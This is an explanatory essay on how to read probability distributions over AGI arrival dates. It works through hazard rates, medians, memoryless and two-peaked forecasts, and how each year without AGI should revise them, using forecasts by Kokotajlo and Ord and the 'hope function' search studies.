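# Peaks in AGI arrival forecasts, and what a year without AGI does to them

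## What a forecast of AGI's arrival date contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so careful forecasters spread probability over many possible dates, and some reserve some probability for the possibility that it never comes. People in the field usually call this arrival distribution a "timeline". Its shape matters most when a likely year goes by without AGI. If 2030 ends without AGI, for example, a forecaster has to decide whether to expect it soon after, because it must by then be close, or much later, because its absence suggests that the problem was harder than it looked.

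On 16 May 2022, a user called jchan published a post on the online forum LessWrong titled "To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise 'bumpy'?" A bimodal distribution has two separate peaks with a less likely period between them. A bumpy one has local rises in probability, whether or not they amount to two full peaks. jchan gave the example of someone who thinks AGI is likely before 2050, but who would conclude from a 2050 without AGI that it was impossible, that it needed far more advanced technology than expected, or that civilisation had partly collapsed in the meantime. At some point, such a person's expected date would jump rather than slip by a year with each year that passes.

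One reply argued for bumpiness in terms of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind current AI. It said that either ordinary progress in deep learning reaches AGI, probably within two decades, or a big roadblock lies ahead that only a major scientific breakthrough will remove. The respondent thought the first possibility produced the one clear bump in the forecast. Whole brain simulation, running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, might add another at some unknown date. The breakthrough would add none, because it could come at any time and no day is more likely than the day before. The forecast therefore had one early peak and no clear second one. The leap that jchan described can still happen, because of a quantity that charts of these forecasts seldom show.

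### Density, survival and the yearly chance

The table holds an invented forecast, made at the start of 2027.

| Year | Probability that AGI arrives in this year | Cumulative probability at year's end | Survival probability at year's end | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% | 70% | 22% |
| 2029 | 18% | 48% | 52% | 26% |
| 2030 | 15% | 63% | 37% | 29% |
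| 2031 | 12% | 75% | 25% | 32% |
| 2032 | 9% | 84% | 16% | 36% |
| Later or never | 16% | | | |

The second column is the density, the probability that AGI arrives in a given stretch of time, here a year. Most published charts plot the density. Adding it up from the top row to a given date gives the cumulative probability, the chance that AGI has arrived by that date. Subtracting the cumulative probability from one gives the survival probability, the chance that AGI has not arrived by then.

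The mode is the most likely date, where the density peaks. In this forecast it is 2028. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The cumulative probability is 48% at the end of 2029, so the median falls early in 2030. An 80% interval runs from the date with 10% of the probability before it to the date with 10% after it. Here it starts at the end of 2027 and ends sometime after 2032.

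The last column, the yearly chance, is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. Statisticians call it the hazard rate. It equals the probability for that year divided by the survival probability at the end of the previous year. For 2031 that is 12 divided by 37, or 32%.

From 2028 to 2032 the density falls from 20% to 9%, while the yearly chance rises from 22% to 36%. The 9% is the probability, as of the start of 2027, that five years pass without AGI and it then arrives in 2032. It is small mostly because the forecast gives only a 25% chance of five years without AGI. For someone who has reached January 2032 without AGI, the chance that it arrives that year is 9 out of the remaining 25 points, or 36%.

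The yearly chance falls from one year to the next only if the density shrinks by a larger fraction than the yearly chance itself. In 2028 the yearly chance is 22%, so the density would have to drop from 20% to below about 15.6% in 2029 for the yearly chance to fall. It drops only to 18%, so the yearly chance rises. If the two fractions match exactly every year, the forecast is memoryless, meaning that the remaining wait stays the same however long one has waited. A peak in a chart of dates is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think that the yearly chance will be lower after the peak year.

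The yearly chance of AGI after 2032 depends on how the 16 points in the bottom row are distributed, which the table doesn't show. If half of them fall in 2033, the yearly chance for 2033 is 50%. If they are spread evenly over forty years, at 0.4 points a year, it is 2.5%, down from 36% the year before. The two forecasts have the same mode, median and figures up to 2032, but they imply opposite expectations if AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of that year. The second also produces jchan's leap with only a long thin tail and no second peak.

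### Kokotajlo's distribution in 2026

Real forecasts have the same parts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has been unusually open about his probabilities. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord went through one of Kokotajlo's distributions in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought. That distribution is for the arrival date of an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", a demanding version of AGI.

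The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such a system exists by then, so quoting 2028 alone as his forecast would be misleading. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. The mode comes before the median because much of the probability is concentrated in the next few years and the rest is spread thinly over decades.

Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to all later terms together. Like the density column above, these are shares of the total probability. Dividing each share by the probability remaining at the start of its term gives the chance that AGI arrives in that term if it hasn't arrived earlier. If the current term ends without AGI, 72 points remain, and 35 of them are in the next term, a 49% chance. If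 that term also passes without AGI, 37 points remain, and 13 of them are in the term after it, a 35% chance. Expressed as a constant rate within each period, the yearly chance is about 11% up to January 2029, 15% in the next term and 10% in the one after. From 2037 to 2050 it averages less than about 6%, because more than 10 of the last 24 points must lie beyond 2050.

So Kokotajlo's yearly chance is higher, on average, in the four years after the term that contains his mode than in the years leading up to it. The chance falls only after that. Averages over whole terms are too coarse to show which year has the highest chance. They also describe what his early 2026 distribution implies if the only news is that AGI has not arrived, and a real forecaster in 2033 would know much more.

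Confusing a forecast's mode with its median has already caused public misunderstanding. Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, recalled in episode *50* of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026) that its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was his most likely year. Months later, several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast. He and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the reports had compared his old mode with a different kind of figure. Some reports had also mistaken Lifland's settings in the group's forecasting model for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to December 2030, but by less than a comparison with 2027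 suggested.

The new figure, which many newspapers quoted, came from running the forecasting model once with every uncertain input, such as how fast AI abilities are currently growing, set to its median value. This is not quite the same as a median forecast, which is found by drawing the inputs at random thousands of times and taking the middle of the resulting dates. The AI Futures Project warns that the two methods sometimes give significantly different answers because the inputs interact.

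Ord remarks that when a forecaster names a year, most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He would rather forecasters conveyed the whole spread. A simpler remedy is to quote two points instead of one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends this for surveys of AI researchers, and suggests saying that the experts put a 20% chance on full automation of tasks or occupations becoming feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Two points give some idea of the distribution's width, but they don't show bumps or long tails, which depend on how the probability is spread between and beyond them.

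Since Ord wrote, Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their medians for this milestone earlier, by about a year and a half in April 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and slightly again in an August post. That post also changed what the forecasts predict. The AI Futures Project admitted that its members had not been clear whether they were predicting what will happen or what would happen if nobody held AI back, and that some had assumed the first and some the second. Starting in August, all their forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The late part of such a distribution therefore covers only worlds in which AGI turns out to be technically hard or slow to build, and excludes those in which a government halts development for ten years. A reader who wants the actual date has to add such delays back in. A year without AGI during a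 government halt would be much weaker evidence against the conditional forecast than a year without AGI when work was unhindered.

### Probability on "never"

A forecast may assign some probability to AGI never arriving. AGI might be impossible, humanity might permanently decide against it, or a catastrophe might end the attempt. Suppose that 5 of the 16 leftover points in the invented forecast stand for "never". The median is still early in 2030, but the mean wait is no longer finite. The mean is the sum of each possible wait multiplied by its probability, and "never" is an infinite wait, so any probability of "never", however small, makes the sum infinite. The median has no finite value only when "never" has half the probability or more.

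Even if a forecast gives no probability to AGI never arriving, its mean is a poor guide because remote dates affect it so strongly. Moving one percentage point of probability from 2033 to 2533 adds five years to the mean but leaves the mode and median unchanged. The median is also more robust than the mean for the remaining wait, which is the time from now until AGI given that it has not arrived yet.

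Putting some probability on "never" also limits how the yearly chance can behave over time. If "never" gets 5%, the survival probability cannot fall below 5%, so the yearly chance must eventually fall towards zero. Anyone who takes seriously the possibility that AGI is impossible must therefore grow more pessimistic at some stage of a long enough wait. With 5% on "never" and most of the rest in the next decade, though, the yearly chance can rise for years before it falls.

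A survey can keep "never" from muddling the dates by asking about it separately. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts and practised forecasters, for the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, by a test described below. It then asked for the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. The experts' median answer to the second question was 2050. That date is conditional on AGI arriving, which is easy to miss. If a respondent gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and named 2050 as her median year if it did, her probability of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. Her unconditional median would be later than 2050.

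### Deciding that AGI has not arrived

All of these calculations assume that AGI has not arrived, and people disagree about when that assumption holds. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that current frontier AI should already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, but he concedes that the matter is open to debate. He compares the situation to hiking up a mountain that rises through a cloud. From the valley, the hikers can see that they will enter the cloud and later stand above it. On the slope, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't say at which step they entered. Similarly, the concept of AGI was useful for planning from a distance, but it becomes less useful as AGI gets closer.

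People were claiming that AGI was arriving or had arrived before the present systems existed. The day before jchan asked about bumpy timelines, another LessWrong member, David Udell, posted "Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI", about a DeepMind model built to handle many different kinds of task. In January 2023, Logan Zoellner declared on the same forum that AGI had arrived in 2022. LessWrong's index lists both posts among hundreds by people who continued to forecast AGI. A forecaster with a low bar for AGI has no arrival left to forecast, while one with a high bar counts the same year as another without AGI and adjusts the remaining dates accordingly.

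A stricter definition can make a forecast easier to measure, but it can make the date depend on things other than what AI can do. Kokotajlo has at times forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. That date depends on the hardest one per cent, some of which may stay with people because of legal responsibility or personal trust. Ord instead uses a threshold that is hard to measure but that he thinks plans depend on. His forecast, with a median of 2038, is for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad, and fast enough at research to double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

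In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters predict when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI must be a commercially available system, and one of the criteria is that it outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The vote gives the question a definite answer, but it makes the date depend on the panel's opinion as well as on the machines, so a panel slow to agree would push the date back even if the machines were the same.

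One reader objected, in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, that nobody had said what "virtually" means in "virtually all cognitive tasks". Another commented on a LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. He read the chart as giving about a 50% chance by July 2029, and asked whether that included designing and programming a robot good enough to win a university robotics competition, with the physical work done perfectly and few redesigns allowed. The answer was "Yes." People could check that claim in 2029, and it is far more definite than "virtually all cognitive tasks".

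## How a year without AGI changes the dates that remain

Suppose a year passes without AGI and a forecaster learns nothing else. She has to delete the dates that have passed and divide the probability of each remaining date by the survival probability, so that the total is 100% again. Statisticians call this conditioning. The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, derives it from Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and remarks that the result is reasonable enough to write down without the theorem. A year without AGI was impossible if the true date fell within that year and certain if the true date is later, so the probabilities of all later dates rise by the same factor and their ratios stay the same.

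In the invented forecast of the previous section, 2027 had 10% of the probability. If that year ends without AGI, the forecaster divides each remaining probability by 0.9. The figure for 2028 rises from 20% to 22%, 2029 from 18% to 20%, and "later or never" from 16% to 18%. AGI is still twice as likely to arrive in 2029 as in 2032. If the probability is spread evenly within each year, the median moves from February to June 2030. Twelve months have passed and the median has moved four months later, so the remaining wait is eight months shorter.

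A year without AGI doesn't change the yearly chances for the years that remain. The 36% for 2032 is the chance that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't arrived earlier, so it stays at 36% when an earlier year passes without AGI.

Caves was arguing against a rival rule from J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist. Gott assumes that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life, which gives it a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Caves imagines a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and who wakes to find that it has run for 20. Gott's rule gives him a two-in-three chance of at least ten more minutes, although he has exactly ten. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on things whose expected remaining life grows with age, is more favorable to the rule, but mainly as a starting estimate for someone who knows little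 besides the age. A forecaster who has put a probability on every date has already used more information than that.

### Why waiting never brings the median date forward

Write S(t) for the survival probability at date t. For a forecaster who has reached date s without AGI, the new median is the date m at which

S(m) = S(s) / 2

because by then half of the probability that was left at s has gone. S never rises as time passes. A later s therefore sets a target that is lower or the same, and the curve can't reach a lower target sooner. So waiting alone never moves the median date earlier. The same argument works for the 10% and 90% dates, with a different fraction in place of one half. If the curve never gets down to the target, because too much probability sits on "never", the median is "never".

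The remaining wait is another matter, since the date may slip by less than a year for each year of waiting, or by more. Suppose that a few weeks pass which held 2 points of probability. The target drops by 1 point, so the median has to move on by the time the forecast takes to use up 1 point around the old median. In symbols, with f for the density and h for the yearly chance, taken as a rate at each instant, f(m) times the speed of the median equals f(s)/2. Since f = h × S, and S(m) is half of S(s), this simplifies to

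speed of the median date = h(s) / h(m)

which is today's yearly chance divided by the yearly chance at the median date. If the chance at the median date is twice today's, the date slips by six months a year and the wait shrinks. If the two are equal, the wait holds. If the chance at the median date is a third of today's, the date slips by three years a year and the wait grows by two.

Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast has a single peak, and its median was about four years away when he made it. Ord's *Broad Timelines* lists the share of the forecast's probability that falls in each presidential term, and the later medians can be estimated from those shares. If the current term ends in January 2029 without AGI, the median moves to the spring of 2033, still a little over four years from then. If the next term also ends without AGI, the median moves to the early 2040s, nearly ten years from then,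 assuming the probability from 2037 to 2050 is spread roughly evenly.

### The memoryless case

A memoryless forecast has the same distribution of remaining waits at every date. The chance of another t years without AGI then doesn't depend on how many years have already passed, which means that

S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t)

for every s and t. Let q be the chance of getting through one year without AGI, and leave out the trivial cases where q is 0 or 1. Two years have a survival probability of q × q, and n years have qⁿ. Two half-years make one year, so half a year has the square root of q, and by the same reasoning any fraction a/b of a year has q to the power a/b. Lengths of time that are not fractions, such as √2 years, lie between fractions that are as close as one likes on either side. Because S never rises, its value there can only be q to that power too. So S(t) = qᵗ throughout, which is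 the exponential distribution, and no other continuous distribution will do. A forecaster who counts only in whole years stops at qⁿ, the geometric distribution.

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 6.6 years in 2027 and still 6.6 years in 2057 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Each year without AGI therefore makes the median date a year later.

In the LessWrong post that opened this subject, jchan also wrote that AGI's absence changes expectations under any forecast that isn't exponential. This follows from the proof that only an exponential forecast keeps the same distribution of remaining waits as time passes without AGI. But the claim doesn't establish how large the change is or whether the wait gets longer or shorter, so it doesn't support a leap of decades. If "expectation" means the calendar date, an exponential forecast changes too.

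A year without AGI can also change a forecast without changing its median remaining wait. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) uses the exponential curve to model the chance that an AI system gets through a long task without a fatal mistake, and writes that only an exponential curve has the same median remaining life from every starting point. That's slightly too strong. If the yearly chance of AGI alternates between 20% and 37.5%, and the risk is constant within each year, the chance of no AGI over any two-year period is 0.8 × 0.625, or exactly one half. The median remaining wait is therefore always two years, but the chance of AGI in the coming year keeps changing, so the forecast isn't memoryless.

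Probability on "never" also breaks memorylessness, even when the rest of the forecast is exponential. Suppose a forecast puts 5% on "never" and gives AGI a 95% chance of being possible, with a 10% chance of arriving each year if it is. The probability of "never" rises to 13% after ten years without AGI, 30% after twenty, and just over half after twenty-eight, when the median becomes "never". The yearly chance, averaged over both possibilities, falls from 9.5% at the start to 7% after twenty years, though it is still 10% if AGI is possible. Ord makes the general point in a footnote that if something might last for ever, the chance that it will do so grows with its age.

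### Rising, falling and humped yearly chances

For the mean remaining wait there is an exact formula, which Gupta and Bradley (2008), in *On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate*, give for the lifetimes of machine components. Take the area under the survival curve from now on, and divide it by the survival probability now:

mean wait at s = (1 / S(s)) × ∫ S(u) du, from u = s to infinity

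Each future year adds to the wait in proportion to the chance that AGI still hasn't come. From this they derive how fast the mean wait changes:

change per year = h(s) × (mean wait at s) − 1

The −1 is the time that has passed. The other term is the effect of discarding the worlds in which AGI has just arrived, which had the shortest waits. With a yearly chance of 10% and a mean wait of 10 years, the two terms cancel and the mean wait stays the same. If the mean wait is 15 years instead, it grows by half a year per year. The mean wait can stay constant only if the yearly chance does too, so the alternating forecast above, whose median wait is fixed, can't have a fixed mean wait. These results require a finite mean, so the forecast can't put any probability on AGI never arriving.

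A year without AGI shortens both the mean and the median remaining wait if the yearly chance rises at every future date, and lengthens both if it falls at every future date. The Weibull distribution covers both cases. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper on how long alien civilisations might last, describes it as a common generalisation of the exponential, with one extra parameter, in which the yearly chance is proportional to a power of elapsed time. The yearly chance rises if that parameter, called the shape, is above 1, stays constant if it is 1, and falls if it is below 1.

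In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The yearly chance starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then falls slowly back towards zero. Engineers call this shape an upside-down bathtub, and *Preventive Maintenance of a Two-Unit Priority Standby System with Repair* (2026) lists the lognormal as a standard example. The table compares four invented forecasts, each with a median wait of five years at the start. The lognormal one has about two thirds of its probability between 1.8 and 13.6 years.

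| Forecast | Yearly chance | Median wait after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 2 | Rises | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Exponential | Constant | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | Falls | 11.3 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 25.0 |
| Lognormal | Rises, then falls | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.3 |

At first, all four forecasters would have given the same date for AGI. Five years later, knowing only that it hasn't arrived, one expects it in about two more years and another in fifteen.

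As years pass without AGI, the lognormal forecast's median wait first shrinks and then grows. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* (2025) contains a similar lemma for the mean wait. If the yearly chance rises to a single peak and then falls, and the mean wait is shrinking at the outset, it shrinks to a minimum and then grows. In this forecast, the yearly chance peaks after about three years, but the median wait is shortest after about two. At that point, the median date is far enough past the peak that the yearly chance there equals the yearly chance at the two-year mark. The median wait can therefore grow while the chance for the coming year is still rising.

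Statisticians disagree about whether the lognormal curve suits waiting times. *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* (2025) concludes from the curve's long decline towards zero that it is unsuitable for data on failures and survival. But *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), which measures how long stored facts last before newer ones replace them, found that the lognormal fitted better than the Weibull in every experiment. Both can be right, since machines wear out and facts mostly don't. Someone who draws a lognormal curve for AGI because it has a plausible hump and a long tail also accepts that, after enough years without AGI, its arrival in any given year becomes very unlikely.

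### A forecast with two peaks

A hypothetical forecaster at the start of 2027 gives 60% to AGI arriving in 2027–2031 and 40% to 2040–2059, with each share spread evenly over its years. She gives no probability to the years between or to AGI never arriving. Each early year therefore gets 12 percentage points and each late year gets 2. The total reaches 50% after four years and two months, so her median is early 2031. The table shows how her forecast changes as the years pass if the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived.

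| Start of | Points left | Chance in the coming year | Median date | Median wait (years) | Mean wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 12% | March 2031 | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| 2028 | 88 | 14% | September 2031 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| 2029 | 76 | 16% | Start of 2041 | 12 | 11.8 |
| 2030 | 64 | 19% | Start of 2044 | 14 | 12.9 |
| 2031 | 52 | 23% | Start of 2047 | 16 | 14.7 |
| 2032 | 40 | 0% | Start of 2050 | 18 | 18 |
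| 2040 | 40 | 5% | Start of 2050 | 10 | 10 |

During 2027 her forecast changes as any forecast with a rising yearly chance does. Her median moves six months later, and the wait until that date gets shorter. At the end of August 2028, her median jumps from the end of 2031 to the start of 2040, though nothing has happened in the world to cause it. By then 20 points of probability have gone and the remaining 80 are split equally between the two periods, so the median skips the eight years to which she gives no probability. The mean hardly moves at that moment because it changes gradually.

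By the end of 2029, her probability of AGI arriving in 2030 has risen from 12% to about 19%, even though her median has moved from 2031 to 2044. The probability for 2030 rises because the 12 points she gave that year are now out of the 64 that remain instead of the original 100. The median moves later because more than half of the remaining points, 40 of the 64, lie in 2040 or later.

The two periods can also be treated as rival scenarios. Over three years without AGI, her probability for the early scenario falls from 60% to 37.5%. But that scenario now has only two years left, so if it is correct, the chance of AGI in the coming year has risen from one in five to one in two. Her overall chance of AGI in the coming year therefore rises from 12% (60% × 1/5) at the start to 18.75% (37.5% × 1/2) at the end of 2029.

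If someone asked her in January 2030 for a single date, her answer would give a poor idea of her view. She would say 2044, even though she would put only about a 3% chance on that year and almost 40% on AGI arriving within the next two years. The mean wait would be no better, since it implies a date in late 2042.

She could also have worked all of this out in January 2027. She gave a 64% chance then to reaching 2030 without AGI, so she could expect that she would probably announce a median of 2044 or later one day. Her 2031 median was still honest, because it also counted the 36% of cases in which AGI arrives before 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2030, the chance that it arrives by the old median date in March 2031 is 14/64, or about 22%. Multiplying this by the 64% chance of getting that far gives 14%, and adding the 36% gives the original 50%.

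### The odds between scenarios

The change in the weights follows a short rule, which works for any mixture, a distribution made by weighting two or more scenarios. For scenarios A and B,

new odds of A to B = old odds × S_A / S_B

where S_A and S_B are the chances of having got this far without AGI if A or B is true. In the example the old odds are 60 to 40. By the end of 2029 the early scenario has a survival probability of 2/5 and the late one has 1, so the new odds are 24 to 40, or 37.5%. With more than two scenarios, the forecaster multiplies each weight by its own survival probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. "Never" always has a survival probability of 1, so its weight grows whenever any other scenario gave some probability to the time that has passed.

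How much a year without AGI changes the odds between the scenarios depends on how much their probabilities for that year differ. If the early scenario had put all its probability into 2031, the years 2027 to 2030 would have left the odds at 60 to 40, and a 2031 without AGI would have ruled that scenario out.

A forecast that combines several scenarios can also have a falling yearly chance of AGI, even if the chance is constant in each scenario. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to an easy world, where the yearly chance of AGI is 30%, and a hard one, where it is 2%. Her chance for the first year is 16%. The probability of five years without AGI is 17% in the easy world and 90% in the hard one, so after five such years the easy world's weight is down to 16% and her chance for the next year is about 6%. Her chance falls because she has learned that she probably lives in the hard world, not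 because AGI has become harder to build. Ord explains this with a radioactive isotope whose half-life is unknown. The longer a particle lasts, the longer one should expect it to keep lasting, though the particle itself hasn't changed. Laplace's rule for unbroken runs is a special case of the same reasoning.

Ord also considers a forecaster who thinks that the yearly chance of AGI is rising. Suppose it rises as a power of time, but she doesn't know the curve's overall height and treats every height from zero to some maximum as equally likely. In the long run her expected wait still grows, because each year without AGI lowers her estimate of the whole curve faster than the curve rises. The effect disappears only if the chance rises exponentially or faster. With exponential growth, his formula implies that her forecast eventually becomes close to memoryless, with a median wait equal to the time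 the underlying yearly chance takes to double. If she thinks it doubles every two years, her median forecast would eventually always be two years away.

The result depends on allowing chances arbitrarily close to zero. If she is sure the chance is above some minimum, however small, the wait eventually stops growing.

### What a year brings besides an absence

So far, the forecaster has used only one fact from each year, that AGI did not arrive. She can also learn from test results, new research, investment and laws. To use this evidence, she multiplies the odds by one more ratio, the probability of the evidence under scenario A divided by its probability under scenario B. Both probabilities are conditional on AGI not having arrived.

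In the earlier example, waiting alone has brought the odds of the early scenario against the late one to 24 to 40 by the end of 2029. If AI has also improved in ways that were three times as likely under the early scenario, the odds become 72 to 40, the chance of AGI in 2030 rises from 19% to 32%, and the median moves from 2044 to the summer of 2031. If progress has instead stalled in a way that was three times as likely under the late scenario, the odds become 8 to 40, the chance for 2030 falls to 8%, and the median moves to the start of 2048. All these forecasts are compatible with the same three years without AGI. A forecast with two peaks is especially sensitive to such evidence, because a modest change in the weights can move the median across the gap between the peaks.

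The condition "given that AGI hadn't arrived" prevents double counting. Someone who has already lowered the probability of the early scenario because AGI didn't arrive by 2029 can't lower it again because no company announced AGI by 2029. Missing a lesser milestone is separate evidence, provided that the early scenario made that milestone likely even if AGI came later.

Evidence can also change the dates within a scenario. If a shortage of electricity delays large data centres by two years, a forecaster might move the early period later without trusting it any less. She would then redraw her curve of yearly chances, which waiting alone never does. To check whether she has redrawn it, she can write down in January 2027 her chance for 2029, assuming AGI doesn't arrive in 2027 or 2028. If she gives a different figure in January 2029, something other than the passing of time has changed her mind.

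Waiting can't move a median earlier, so a move in that direction needs no such check. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, and the second move must have come from evidence or a change of method. A move to a later date is harder to interpret. If the forecaster from the start of this section moves their median from February 2030 to February 2031 after a year without AGI, waiting accounts for only four of those twelve months.

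## What repeated failure says about how hard AGI is

In the previous section's forecast with two separate periods, years without AGI raised the chance for the coming year because fewer of the limited number of early years were left. In the forecast that mixed an easy world with a hard one, they lowered it because the forecaster was learning that the constant yearly chance was probably small.

### A search that may be in the wrong place

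Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for an important letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put it in one of the desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and otherwise it is somewhere else. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk at all, and how likely is it that the next drawer contains it?

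Let L0 be the probability at the outset that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already found empty. Each drawer starts with a probability of L0/n. The empty drawers take i × L0/n out of the total, and dividing the next drawer's share by what remains gives

chance for the next drawer = L0 / (n − i × L0)

The desk still has n − i unopened drawers, all equally likely, so

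chance for the whole desk = L0 × (n − i) / (n − i × L0)

| Drawers found empty | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer should make the searcher less confident that the letter is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. One student explained this by treating the 20% chance that the letter is outside the desk as two extra drawers, so that the letter starts with ten equally likely places. After four empty drawers, six places remain, and four of them are in the desk. The forecaster with two periods was in the same position, with the years 2027 to 2031 as five drawers and a 60% chance that AGI would arrive in one of them.

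An unsuccessful search lowers the chance that the item is anywhere in the desk only if the searcher had some doubt about that to begin with. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each bust he smashes without finding it raises the chance that the pearl is in the next one, but cannot make him doubt his theory. Anyone who is certain that AGI will arrive by some fixed date is in the same position until that date passes.

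Falk and colleagues also discuss a Graham Greene novel in which six guests take turns pulling crackers from a barrel, one of which may contain a bomb. One guest pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. If there is an even chance of a bomb, every place in the queue carries the same 1 in 12 risk beforehand. The danger of the next cracker rises only once earlier ones have proved harmless. The 1 in 12 corresponds to the density of a forecast, and the rising danger corresponds to its yearly chance.

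Few people work this out unaided. The researchers gave 61 students in Massachusetts the desk problem and a similar one about a late-night bus. Of these students, 36 were psychology undergraduates and 25 were in their last years of high school. In the bus problem, 60% of the city's routes still run at that hour, and if this one does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Each student answered two problems, which differed in the story, in whether they asked about the whole search or only the next step, and in whether they asked for numbers or only the direction of change.

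Of the 61 students, 35 saw that hope for the whole search falls, 27 saw that hope for the next step rises, and 12 saw both. None gave three correct numbers for either question. In two thirds of the answers, students held constant something that should have changed. Some left the chance for the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others left the chance for each drawer at 10%, so their chance for the desk fell to 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers, when it should have fallen to 78%, 67% and 33%.

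Forecasters can make both mistakes about AGI. A forecaster makes the first if she gives AGI an 80% chance by 2050, then repeats that figure in 2035 and 2045 merely because nothing has happened to change her mind. The second is to remove each year that passes without AGI from the forecast without raising the probability of the remaining years.

Falk and colleagues suspect that the students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it described what the searcher knew. The students had also learned in statistics classes that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones, and some applied that lesson to the drawers. But the students had nothing at stake, and someone standing at a bus stop at 11:55 might judge better than these answers suggest.

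The researchers then changed the desk to one with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that participants could see the places outside the search. A third of 54 new participants solved this version. In a further group of 109, 44% gave the correct probability for the unlocked drawers as a whole, and 67% gave it for the next drawer. None of these 163 people then solved the bus problem, which needs the same arithmetic but has no visible equivalent of the locked drawers.

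### Checking every year for AGI

Gwern Branwen, a writer who transcribed the paper by Falk and colleagues and put it online, suggested treating each drawer as a year in which people check whether anyone has built AI. He thought this answered a common sneer at old technological forecasts. Suppose someone in 2000 gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2099, spread evenly over the hundred years. After fifty years without AGI, she should still give it an 82% chance of arriving in the remaining fifty, only eight points lower than her original forecast. Her chance for the coming year should rise from 0.9% to 1.6%. Most of the fall in her overall forecast comes near the end, to 47% after ninety years and 8% after ninety-nine.

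The argument needs several assumptions, and the most important is the deadline. Failed years raise the chance for the next one because the forecaster believes that AGI, if it comes at all, must come within a limited number of years. She must also spread her probability fairly evenly over those years. If the same 90% instead follows a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, her overall confidence is still 82% in 2050 but only 17% in 2070. Her chance for the coming year climbs to almost 9% in the late 2050s, then falls below 4% by 2070.

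She must also be able to tell whether a drawer is empty. The equivalent judgment is hard for AGI when people disagree about what counts as AGI. Research ideas are also hard to rule out, since a method can fail because it is wrong or because nobody has yet tried it with enough data and computing power. Falk and colleagues suggest allowing for a searcher who may overlook a letter that is there. If she overlooks it half the time and keeps failing to find it, her chance of finding it in the next drawer rises from 5% for the first to 7.7% for the eighth. If she finds nothing in all eight and starts again at the first, that chance drops to 4.2%, although there is still a 67% chance that the letter is in the desk.

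### When failure eliminates nothing

In another of the paper's examples, an absent-minded professor immediately forgets which drawers she has opened and may open the same one again. If the letter is in the desk, every attempt has a one-in-eight chance of finding it, however many have failed. After four failed attempts, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 70%, and the chance that she finds it on the next attempt is 8.8%. After seven, the chances are 61% and 7.6%. Both fall here because each failure gives her a reason to doubt that the letter is in the desk without reducing the number of drawers she might open next.

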